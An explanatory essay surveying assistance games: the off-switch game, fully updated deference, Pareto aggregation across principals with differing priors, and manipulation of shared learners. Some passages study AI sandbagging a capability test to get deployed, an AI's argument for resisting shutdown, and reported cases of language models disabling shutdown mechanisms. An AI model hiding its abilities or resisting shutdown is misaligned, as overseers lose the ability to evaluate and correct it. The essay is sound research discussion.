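The pedagogic robot was no more accurate when given the mixed model, even though that model predicted people's behaviour much better. Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts behaviour better can even lead to worse inferences. Suppose only Cs ever ask for the stage lights. If a model is wrong about how often they ask, it will predict badly, but a robot using it will still correctly infer that anyone who asks is a C. A model that is right about how often Cs ask could lead to worse inferences if it were wrong about a choice that both types make.

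This is good evidence for taking people's choices literally when their intentions are unclear. But it comes from one small experiment with a simple grid, and people who use the same system every day may learn to teach it more consistently.

### Beliefs about beliefs

John Harsanyi, whose theorem on weighted sums came up earlier, also devised the standard way to model players who do not know each other's preferences. In his model, chance first assigns each player a type, and each player sees only their own. The model assumes that all players share the same prior over types. Without a shared prior, the model has to describe what each player thinks the game is, what each thinks the others think it is, and so on.

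*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) represents players' beliefs with a set of *subjective models*. Each model contains a description of the game and, for every player, a probability distribution over the models in the set. Because each of those models contains distributions of its own, beliefs can be nested to any depth. The only restriction is that players know their own beliefs. One of the models is the true one, but a player may give it zero probability.

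One example is an AI system that misunderstands a test. A human evaluator can see how capable the system is and wants to deploy it only if it reports its capability honestly. The system's goal is to be deployed, but it assumes that the evaluator cannot see its capability and is looking for dangerous skills. Under those assumptions, reporting a low capability is always a good strategy. A highly capable system would therefore hide its skills, and the evaluator would notice and refuse to deploy it.

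That outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either the real game or the imagined one. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that equilibria exist in their models, but argue they are often unrealistic because they can require players to respond well to strategies they have no reason to expect. They propose cutting off the chain of beliefs at some depth and working outwards from there, with each player responding to the players they imagine.

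In Ben's case, the innermost player is the assistant he imagines, which starts from 50% and books a concert after one concert choice. Ben's best response is to choose the concert once and stop. The real assistant can respond well if its model of Ben includes his mistake. It can then infer that a Q who had picked the concert by accident would expect to be sent to one and would usually choose again to prevent it. Since Ben stopped, he is probably a C. With the same figures as before, the probability that he is a C rises from 0.15 to 0.61, and the assistant books the concert.

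The person and the machine can therefore cooperate well without a common prior, as long as the machine is right about what the person thinks it assumes. If the machine is wrong about that, it does worse than if it had ignored his stopping. The literal figure of 0.15 lies between 0.02 and 0.61, much as the literal robot's results lie between the pedagogic robot's best and worst.

### When does an uncertain machine let a person decide?

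The assistant could also ask Ben whether to book the concert. He can answer without knowing the assistant's prior, so asking avoids much of the trouble with teaching. But that prior still affects whether the assistant asks.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision in a setting with higher stakes. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

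A rational person allows the action exactly when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. This can't be lower than the value of the better alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch. If the robot is certain of *U*, waiting gains nothing even when the person is rational, and it is worse than not waiting if she might make a mistake.

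People do make mistakes, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that only five numbers then matter. Let *p* be the probability that the action is good, *g* the average gain if it is good, and *l* the average loss if it is bad. Let *r*₊ be the probability that the person decides correctly when the action is good, and *r*₋ the same when it is bad. The value of waiting is

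*p* · *g* · *r*₊ − (1 − *p*) · *l* · (1 − *r*₋).

Waiting is better than acting at once if (1 − *p*) · *l* · *r*₋ is greater than *p* · *g* · (1 − *r*₊), that is, if the losses she prevents outweigh the gains she blocks by mistake.

Suppose the library will hold a quiet evening for a member unless the assistant changes the booking to a concert. The change is worth 2 to a C and −1 to a Q. The table gives the expected value of each option, counting the quiet evening as 0.

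| Probability that the member is a C | Book the concert | Ask a member who never errs | Ask a member with *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Ben, before he has chosen) | −0.85 | 0.10 | −0.17 |
| 0.147 (Ben, after one concert choice) | −0.56 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.40 (a random member) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 1 (a certain C) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.76 |

With *β* = 1, asking is best when the probability of C is between 13% and 75%. An assistant that starts from 5% will not ask a new member, because it expects most requests for a concert to be mistakes. If 40% of members are Cs, this policy loses an average of 0.54 per member. After Ben's one choice, asking is just worthwhile, provided it is almost no trouble for him. If the assistant has misread his stopping and put the probability at 2%, it will not ask.

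Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar result for a robot whose uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting is

*σ*² · E[slope] − |*μ*| · P(override).

The slope measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as *U* rises. An override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the person when it is uncertain and she is responsive, and more reason to ignore her when it has a strong opinion about the action. Sometimes it should ignore her. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

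Designers might make a machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies so that it always defers. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, this increased deference but made the robot less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior.

*The Off-Switch Game* takes the robot's uncertainty as given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives it from data. The person first sends the robot comparisons between options, and the robot uses them to compute a posterior before deciding whether to act, do nothing or defer. The paper reaches the same conclusions as *The Off-Switch Game*, and adds that if communication carries a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

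In a simulation, 1,000 people each supplied 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best guess about each person's utilities never deferred, while robots with even a rough posterior sometimes did. Developers commonly keep only a single best guess when training language models.

All of this assumes that both players know the prior, an assumption Benavoli and colleagues call "unlikely to hold in real-world applications". A wrong prior does little harm once the person has received a proposal, since her best answer does not depend on the prior. The prior matters earlier, when she decides which comparisons to send and the robot decides whether to consult her.

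The form of the questions can matter too. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that people who must choose between options they cannot compare will look unreliable, because they may choose differently each time. The robot then has less reason to defer to them. Letting people say they cannot compare the options would avoid this.

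### What happens when the machine has nothing left to learn?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection to relying on uncertainty for control.

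In the article's example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely and expects people to know which is right. It starts to act on the first one and sees its programmers reach for the off switch. It concludes that the first is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. If the best compromise between them would score 0.5 on either, and people left to themselves would score 0.7 on the right one, shutting down is better than pursuing the compromise.

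But the AI can also avoid shutdown, keep observing people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. If it is more capable than people, it might score close to 1. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Designers cannot easily fix this by making the AI expect to learn nothing from people. The AI was willing to shut down only because it expected people's actions to reflect the right utility function, which is also what lets it learn from them. An AI whose uncertainty could never be resolved would have no reason to defer either. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will be as hard to correct as one that had its final objective from the start.

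Dan's case shows how this could happen on a small scale. He is the member who slightly prefers concerts, but the assistant mistakes him for a Q. After a hundred of his typical choices, the assistant treats a request for a concert as a slip, and he would have to ask fourteen times in a row before it changed his booking.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, includes an exchange between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation had raised the objection. Russell replied that an AI should never become certain of something badly wrong. He said this could happen only if its designers had given the truth a prior probability of zero, for example by assuming that people want the universe filled with paperclips and are undecided only about the colour. Even if the prior did exclude the truth, he added, an AI whose utility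 function ended up 0.1% away from the true one would probably still serve people far better than they could serve themselves.

Russell also argued that "avoid shutdown and keep observing" is an action like any other. It might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the AI is sure people would allow it, the reasoning of the off-switch game applies and the AI should ask first.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would by then have settled on an average far from what they value. Even an AI with a perfect rule would not accept correction, though it would not need any. If the designers had made a mistake in the rule, the AI would not let them fix it.

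According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of people's utilities that nobody can correct. The results on misspecification give some reason to think it could. Russell's first reply deals with utility functions missing from the prior, but a machine whose prior includes the right one can still reach the wrong answer because its model of how people choose is wrong. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued, behaviour alone cannot rule this out. Russell's point about small errors is reassuring only if the errors are small in terms of what people care about.

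The objection is weaker against machines that still have a lot to learn and need people's help to learn it. The library's assistant cannot stop a librarian from turning it off, and it learns about members mainly by asking them. Uncertainty gives systems like this a reason to defer, and designers can improve the choice model while they do. It is unknown whether designers could improve it quickly enough for a much more capable AI.

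Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking an instruction to shut down above all the machine's other objectives, rather than relying on uncertainty for control. No amount of progress on a task could then justify ignoring the instruction. They cite tests in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In their model, a machine with this ranking is useful and also shuts down when told to. But they acknowledge that the priority would be hard to learn from people's comparisons, so designers would probably have to write this part of the objective by hand.

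## What goes wrong when the people served hold different priors?

Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum assumes that the people served agree on how likely each outcome is. Partners who buy a household robot or governments that share an AI system may disagree about this, and a machine that keeps their weights fixed can then miss a policy that all of them would prefer. That policy gives each of them a weight that depends on how well they predict events. Economists have studied this kind of disagreement since the 1970s, and many conclude that a group can have good reason to ignore a unanimous preference.

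### A bet over a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither has seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure it is red, Bob is 90% sure it is green, and neither cares which colour it is.

An even split gives each 20. Suppose instead that they bet the cake on its colour, so Alice gets all of it if it is red and Bob gets all of it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer the bet.

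No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, an even split scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*). The colour does not affect any of these scores. When *r* is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake and each person gets 20. Bob gets everything when *r* is below one-third, and Alice gets everything when it is above two-thirds.

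If Alice's weight is exactly one-third, an even split ties with giving Bob everything. The robot could then use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would never get more than half the cake. The same is true of Bob if Alice's weight is two-thirds. So with any fixed weights, at least one of them expects 20 or less, compared with 27 from the bet.

### Why the weights have to move

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Here, each principal judges policies by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that after making observations *o*, a machine with a Pareto-optimal policy chooses the action that maximises

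*w*₁ · P₁(*o*) · E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ · P₂(*o*) · E₂[*U*₂].

The initial weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ stay fixed. P₁(*o*) is the probability of the observations under principal 1's prior, given the machine's earlier actions. E₁[*U*₁] is the utility that principal 1 would now expect from the action. The terms for principal 2 are defined in the same way. Expected utility depends on what the machine will do later, so the formula is recursive, and a programmer would solve it backwards from the last step.

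The proof uses the fact that the machine can choose between two policies at random before it starts. The pairs of expected utilities it can achieve therefore form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every Pareto-optimal point lies on the edge of this region and maximises *w*₁ · E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ · E₂[*U*₂] for some pair of weights.

The weighted sum above equals the expected utility in an imaginary problem that begins with a hidden coin toss. With probability *w*₁, the world works as principal 1 believes and the machine's objective is principal 1's utility function. Otherwise, the world works as principal 2 believes and the objective is principal 2's. A Pareto-optimal policy for two principals is therefore an optimal policy for one agent facing a mixture of their two decision problems.

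An optimal agent maximises expected utility at each step, given what it has observed. It cannot see the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule,

P(coin chose principal 1 | *o*) = *w*₁ · P₁(*o*) / (*w*₁ · P₁(*o*) + *w*₂ · P₂(*o*)).

Weighting the two expected utilities by these probabilities gives the formula in the theorem, apart from a shared divisor that doesn't affect the choice.

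Each principal's current weight is therefore a posterior, equal to the initial weight multiplied by the probability that principal's prior gave the observations, then rescaled. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice everything now scores 27 and an even split scores 20. If each had been only 60% sure of the colour, the weights would have changed to 0.6 and 0.4, and the even split would have scored higher, at 20 to 18. Principals with the same prior give the observations the same probability, so their weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

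The theorem needs some care when one weight is zero, because a machine that considers only Alice might pass up a benefit to Bob that would not affect her. A follow-up paper, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018), avoids this problem with a weaker definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal unless another policy is better for both principals.

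The principals still have to agree on the initial weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that serving only one party is also Pareto-optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it.

### The rule in a simulated world

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simulated grid in which an agent walks across ice to a goal. The two principals wanted the agent to reach different goals. Principal 1 believed every move would work as intended, while Principal 2 believed each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

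In the first run, every move worked. The agent initially headed for principal 2's goal, but each successful move multiplied the odds in favour of principal 1 by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes, the odds were about six times their starting value, and the agent turned towards principal 1's goal.

In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to principal 2's goal. A principal who is certain of something can permanently lose all influence after one observation.

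The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how the rule would work with real people. The researchers wrote both sets of beliefs themselves, and the grid was simple enough that the agent always knew where it was.

### Two trustees and a visitor

The same rule applies when principals disagree about other people's preferences. Suppose two trustees, Ella and Frank, share control of the library's assistant with equal weights. Ella wants spare money to go to children's books, while Frank wants it to go to the local archive. Ella thinks 90% of visitors are Qs, and Frank thinks 90% are Cs.

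The assistant sees one visitor choose the quiet evening. With *β* = 1, Ella's prior gave this choice a probability of 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.67, and Frank's gave it 0.18. Ella's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.79, and Frank's falls from 0.5 to 0.21.

The visitor's choice is evidence about what visitors like, not about whether children's books matter more than the archive, yet Ella now has almost four times Frank's influence over the money. Both trustees could have agreed to this in advance. If the whole sum goes to whoever has more weight after one visitor, Ella thinks she will win with probability 0.67, and Frank thinks he will win with probability 0.82. If each trustee values the money in proportion to the amount, both prefer this to an equal split.

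The weights become much more lopsided as more visitors arrive. Suppose that 60% of visitors are Qs and neither trustee ever doubts their own figure. After a hundred visitors, the odds in Ella's favour would typically be tens of millions to one. Both trustees are wrong about the visitors, but Ella is less wrong than Frank. As with Cleo, whose type was missing from the assistant's list, Bayes' rule gives nearly all the weight to the least bad candidate available.

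Critch considers taking the hidden coin literally, so that the weights become beliefs about which utility function is the right one to pursue. A visitor's choice would then be evidence that Ella's aims are correct. Critch calls this a bit unnatural, because the coin is a fiction that ties facts about the world to claims about what ought to happen. But Critch suggests that people who seem to discover moral answers by observing the world may be following something like this rule.

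### Why not give the group one belief?

A robot could combine Alice's and Bob's beliefs into one probability and their utilities into one utility function, then maximise expected utility. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved that any procedure of this kind that meets four conditions lets one member dictate the group's beliefs. The conditions are that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, its values depend only on the members' values, it adopts any belief that all its members share, and its decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

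In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Philippe Mongin considers a group of two people whose probabilities differ and whose utility functions are not rescaled or reversed copies of each other. He proves that if the group must prefer one option to another whenever both people do, it has to copy one person's probabilities and the same person's utility function. If the group must also side with either person whenever the other is indifferent, even copying one person fails, because the group would be indifferent whenever the person it copied was.

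The cake example shows why. As in Harsanyi's theorem, if the group respects unanimity, its score must be *a* times Alice's expected utility plus *b* times Bob's, for some weights *a* and *b*. The table uses each person's own probabilities to show how the score changes in each state when Alice gets more of the cake.

| Change | If the cake is red | If the cake is green |
|---|---|---|
| From Bob having everything to an even split | 18*a* − *b* | 2*a* − 9*b* |
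| From an even split to Alice having everything | 9*a* − 2*b* | *a* − 18*b* |

If the group has a single probability *p* that the cake is red and a single utility function, the two entries in each row must be in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*. Both rows must therefore have the same ratio, which requires

(18*a* − *b*)(*a* − 18*b*) = (9*a* − 2*b*)(2*a* − 9*b*).

Multiplying this out leaves 325*ab* = 85*ab*, so *a* or *b* must be zero. If *b* is zero, both ratios are nine to one, and the group has adopted Alice's 90% along with her utility function.

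The shifting-weight rule avoids this result because the robot uses Alice's probabilities to judge what is good for Alice and Bob's to judge what is good for Bob, instead of a single shared belief. It therefore prefers to give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. No single utility function over the three divisions of the cake can represent this preference.

Mongin shows more generally that the impossibility disappears if a group can value the same outcome differently in different states of the world, as the shifting-weight objective does. But the group's choices then no longer determine what it believes, and Mongin comments that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox". Mongin also examines intermediate theories that let values vary between states while keeping a definite probability, and finds that versions of the impossibility return.

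### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Many economists respond to the impossibility by questioning whether a group should respect every unanimous preference. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is 85% sure he will win, so he expects a value of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting and prefers to fight.

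Each needs a chance of winning above five-sixths, so they cannot both be right, and at least one would back out if they agreed on the probabilities. They make the same choice because their opposite beliefs offset their opposite preferences. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), written in 1997, argues that people's preferences alone do not give an outside observer a reason to rank one option above another. The observer also needs to know why people have those preferences. For example, everyone may want a new bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. Mongin does not assume that anyone is irrational. In the duel, each man can defend his choice, but an observer can't accept both defences at once.

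Mongin thinks the principle of respecting unanimous preferences gets its appeal from other principles. One is that citizens should have the final say in politics, but people can vote unanimously for a candidate whom some of them do not prefer. Another is that a change that improves everyone's welfare is good, but people do not always prefer what is best for them. For example, a smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better overall.

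Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, explain that Mongin's impossibility theorem matters well beyond duels. It casts doubt on the common practice of judging economic institutions, such as financial markets, by whether everyone expects to gain from them.

The cake bet is also a case of spurious unanimity. Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above two-thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one-third, so no shared belief would make both of them want the bet. If their utilities are on a common scale, the bet produces less total utility than an even split (30 rather than 40) and distributes it less equally, whichever colour the cake turns out to be.

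### Averaging beliefs as well as utilities

Gilboa and colleagues propose respecting unanimity only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. Under their condition, the group must be indifferent between two options if everyone is indifferent between them and agrees on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities. The two sets of weights can differ, and ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

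With equal weights, the group gives each gentleman a 50% chance of winning the duel. Its utility is −2 whoever wins, so it prefers no duel. For the cake, it gives red a 50% probability and chooses the even split. Gilboa and colleagues say only that the two men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, identifies a problem that arises when such a group learns something new. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the second gentleman may have a better weapon and doesn't mind dying. The group's average utility is 0.5 if the first wins and −2 if the second does.

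| | First man is stronger and would win | Second man is stronger and would win | Second man has a better weapon and would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second man's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both men then learn that the second man has no better weapon. If the group applies Bayes' rule to its average belief, the probability that the first man would win rises to 0.50/0.60 = 0.83. If each man updates separately and the group then averages the results, the probability is (0.94 + 0.50)/2 = 0.72. The expected utility of the duel is 0.08 in the first calculation and −0.19 in the second. The group could therefore plan to fight if there is no better weapon, then refuse to fight when it learns there is none.

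Dietrich proposes averaging beliefs geometrically. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two men's probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The first man's chance of winning is then 0.80 in either order. Dietrich proves that, under some mild conditions and with at least three states, geometric averaging is the only kind of belief averaging that fits with Bayes' rule.

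Shifting weights also fix the inconsistency. The first man gave "no better weapon" a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so the news moves the weights on their beliefs to 0.75 and 0.25. The new average is 0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.83, which matches Bayes' rule. A machine could shift its weights on people's beliefs in this way and keep its weights on their utilities fixed. In the library, Ella would then gain influence over the assistant's predictions about visitors but not over how it spends the money. However, Alice and Bob would no longer get the bet they both want.

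Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, also separate the two questions, treating a group's beliefs as a problem about evidence and the weights on its members' utilities as an ethical problem. They derive the form of the ethical part from events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as whether a fast-spinning roulette wheel will stop on red. Respecting unanimity about gambles on such events leads to a weighted sum of utilities and places no constraint on the group's beliefs. A separate condition covers choices between options with only two possible outcomes, when everyone agrees on which outcome is better. If each person has a single set of probabilities, that condition makes the group's beliefs an average of theirs but leaves the ethical weights open.

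Even agreement about probabilities can be superficial. Dietrich imagines a group who all believe that Brexit will damage Britain's economy. Some think government advisers correctly predicted the damage, while others think the advisers wrongly denied it. Pivato and Tchouante describe similar cases in which people agree only because each has different private information, and they might all change their minds if they shared it. Dietrich therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree about everything, including the beliefs behind their conclusions.

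People can also agree for opposite reasons when their beliefs are identical but imprecise. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. Both think the probability of state A could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob −70 in state A and 30 in state B. The status quo gives both 0.

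Ann can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at a probability of 0.8 the reform is worth 10 to her. Bob can't either, because at 0.2 it is worth 10 to him. If society respects this shared hesitation, it must not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. Yet the reform gives the two of them an average utility of −20 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura conclude that society should respect shared hesitation only when people have the same tastes over the outcomes. Agreement between people who use the same set of priors can still be spurious, which is a risk for machines that keep such a set as a precaution.

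### Should a machine settle bets?

Some people in this dispute accept any preference that everyone shares before the facts are known, so a machine built on their view ends up settling bets among the people it serves. Their opponents reject unanimity that depends on opposed beliefs, and so give up some agreements that everyone involved would have signed.

Critch and Russell want people to choose shared machines over separate ones. They worry that nations unable to agree on a joint AI system might race to build rival systems, leaving less time to make them safe. A party who expects 27 from sharing is more likely to join than one who expects 20. For the purpose of getting people to share, it does not matter that the two parties cannot both be right.

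Gilboa and colleagues ask what can justify a decision made on society's behalf. Dietrich notes that a later proposal by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) would respect a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could explain it, a test that both the duel and the cake bet fail.

The case for settling bets is strongest when the principals negotiate the terms themselves and are the only people affected. Alice and Bob may reasonably bet their own cake. The case is weaker for the library's members, who never negotiated any terms. Reducing a member's say over the library's evenings because they misjudged what other members like would be hard to defend.

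A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper by Desai and colleagues, doubted that even people who do negotiate would insist on Pareto-optimality, and thought that people often prefer a fairer policy.

A machine that learns from choices may also be unable to tell which unanimous preferences are spurious. Dietrich points out that choices reveal people's beliefs only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same to them in every state of the world. A member who always turns down outdoor concerts may expect rain or may hate getting wet more than other people do, and the choices fit both explanations. Some economists respond by being more cautious about unanimity, while others conclude that talk of underlying beliefs is meaningless and that society should respect every unanimous preference.

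### Would the loser keep to the agreement?

Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach works only if the principals still honour the agreement after the robot has settled their bets. If the robot sees a red cake, Bob gets nothing and has a reason to back out. If either party could insist on half after seeing the colour, neither would value the bet more than an even split.

To study how the losing principal's expectations changed, Desai and colleagues simulated the agent's future 100 times at each step of the two FrozenLake runs, assuming that principal's beliefs were true. When every move worked, principal 2 continued to expect a good result until the agent turned away. Principal 2 thought eight successful moves in a row had only a 17% chance, so it still expected a slip that would reduce principal 1's weight to zero. On the slippery ice, principal 1 stopped expecting a good result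 as soon as the first move failed.

Because the principals in these simulations could not leave, the results show when a principal might be tempted to leave but not whether an agreement would survive.

Critch notes that the theorem ignores what each party could get without a deal, and that a workable agreement should offer each party at least that much. This helps persuade people to sign, but a losing party may make the same comparison later, when it has much less to gain from staying. An agreement that had to remain attractive to every party at every step could include only smaller bets.

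### Why do the principals still disagree?

The theorem also relies on an assumption that Critch and Russell call critical, that the principals know each other's priors and still disagree. Each principal must have heard what the other believes, revised their own beliefs as far as they think reasonable, and settled on a different view. The NIPS reviewer thought this requirement impractical because people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely enough.

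Many disagreements arise because people have seen different things. Suppose Ella and Frank each started out treating every possible share of Qs among visitors as equally likely. Ella then met eight visitors, all Qs, and Frank met eight others, all Cs. By Bayes' rule, Ella now thinks the next visitor has a 90% chance of being a Q, and Frank thinks the next visitor has a 90% chance of being a C.

If they go straight to the assistant with these beliefs, one quiet choice moves their weights to 0.79 and 0.21, as before. Both trustees now revise their estimates as they see more visitors, so their predictions converge and the weights eventually settle. If 60% of visitors are really Qs, the final weights are about 0.96 for Ella and 0.04 for Frank. But if the trustees had first told each other about the visitors they had met, both would have put the chance of a Q at 50%, so they would have had nothing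 to bet on and their weights would have stayed equal.

Critch accepts that the theorem doesn't cover cases where one party knows that the other has seen something useful. Critch suggests that one party could give up some weight in return for the other's information, but leaves open how such a trade would work.

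## Do people have reason to show their true preferences when the posterior sets their weight?

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody tries to mislead a machine they share with others. In an assistance game with one person, that person has no reason to mislead the machine, because they both have the same goal. A machine that serves several people tries to maximise some total, but each person cares about her own share of it, so she may gain by making her preferences look more extreme than they are.

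Suppose Ada and Ben share the hall. The assistant inferred from their earlier records, with *β* = 1, a gap of 1 for her and 2 for him, so it holds concerts. If Ada takes more care and picks the quiet evening 95% of the time instead of 73%, her inferred gap rises to 2.9 and the assistant switches to quiet evenings. Ben can respond by always picking the concert. The assistant can then tell from their records which event each of them prefers, but no longer how much they care.

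A short list of types limits this, since Ada can at most convince the assistant that she is certainly a Q. A longer list would fit unusual members better but would also give Ada more extreme types to imitate.

### Gibbard's theorem

Fickinger and colleagues call this situation a *multi-principal assistance game*. One machine acts for several people, each with a private reward function, and tries to maximise some combination of their true rewards, such as the sum or the minimum. In the version they study most closely, each person gives one demonstration and the machine then acts.

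They call a rule for turning demonstrations into behaviour *straightforward* if everyone has a demonstration that is best for her whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that very few collective decision rules have this property. Applied to demonstrations, the theorem says that a straightforward rule must be one of two kinds, or a lottery over such rules. Either only two outcomes are possible, or one person decides alone by choosing from a fixed menu. (The theorem leaves aside demonstrations that are best only for a knife-edge set of reward functions.)

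A majority vote between a quiet evening and a concert gives members no reason to misreport their preferences, but it ignores how much the Cs care. Once the library adds a talk, every rule with this property either excludes some event or lets one member decide, perhaps one drawn by lot.

Keeping a posterior instead of a single best guess does not help. An earlier version of the work shows that the machine still does best by acting on the average reward, as it does with one person. Acting on the average is a rule for turning demonstrations into behaviour, so the theorem covers it.

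### Working backwards from the average

Some voting rules can be manipulated in principle, but finding the best lie takes too much computation to be practical. Fickinger and colleagues show that a common way of learning from demonstrations lacks even this protection.

The learner describes behaviour by its *features*, such as the number of quiet evenings in a season of ten. It pools everyone's demonstrations and finds the one reward function that makes them most probable. At that point, the expected features of its own behaviour equal the average features of the demonstrations. A member who knows this can work backwards. With *N* demonstrators, she should show

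*N* × (the features she wants from the machine) − (the sum of the others' features).

Suppose Ada would like six quiet evenings out of ten and Ben would like two. If both show what they want, the assistant takes the average and holds four. If Ben is honest, Ada does best by demonstrating 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 quiet evenings, which raises the average to the six she wants. If Ben expects this, he demonstrates none and the assistant holds five. Neither can then do better by changing, although neither has demonstrated their true preference.

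The formula can give a target that no demonstration can reach, such as twelve quiet evenings out of ten. Fickinger and colleagues therefore look for the possible demonstration whose features are closest to the target, measured by squared distance. They describe a demonstration by how often each action occurs in each state at each step. This makes the search a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly.

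They tested this in a five-by-six grid with three features and two people. The strategic person valued the first feature at 0.9 and the second at 1. Her best demonstration was honest when the other person cared only about the first feature, but when the other person cared only about the third, she did better by demonstrating a route she would not have taken for herself.

### Making false demonstrations costly

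Ada's ten quiet evenings would be a worse bargain if she had to sit through them. Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from situations like this, in which a demonstration has consequences for the person who gives it. She then maximises

*λ* × (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from what the machine does afterwards),

where *λ* is the weight she puts on the demonstration itself. In the grid world, the strategic person became honest once *λ* exceeded 100, and the total reward from the machine's behaviour rose significantly. The figure of 100 is not a general threshold, because the solver balanced reward against squared distance between features, which has a different unit.

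Honesty is also best under every possible rule if *λ* is large enough. Suppose rewards are whole numbers no larger than *M*, and each demonstration is a single choice. Anyone who picks something other than her favourite loses at least 1, weighted by *λ*, and can gain at most *M* by misleading the machine, so honesty is best when *λ* is greater than *M*. When rewards are not whole numbers, the bound becomes *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best options. For longer demonstrations, *M* has to be the largest total reward, because the gains from misleading the machine add up over many steps.

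In the library *M* is 2 and *γ* is 1, so the evenings that members choose for themselves would have to matter more than twice as much as all the evenings the assistant chooses later. An assistant that watches for a month and then plans for years will not meet this condition.

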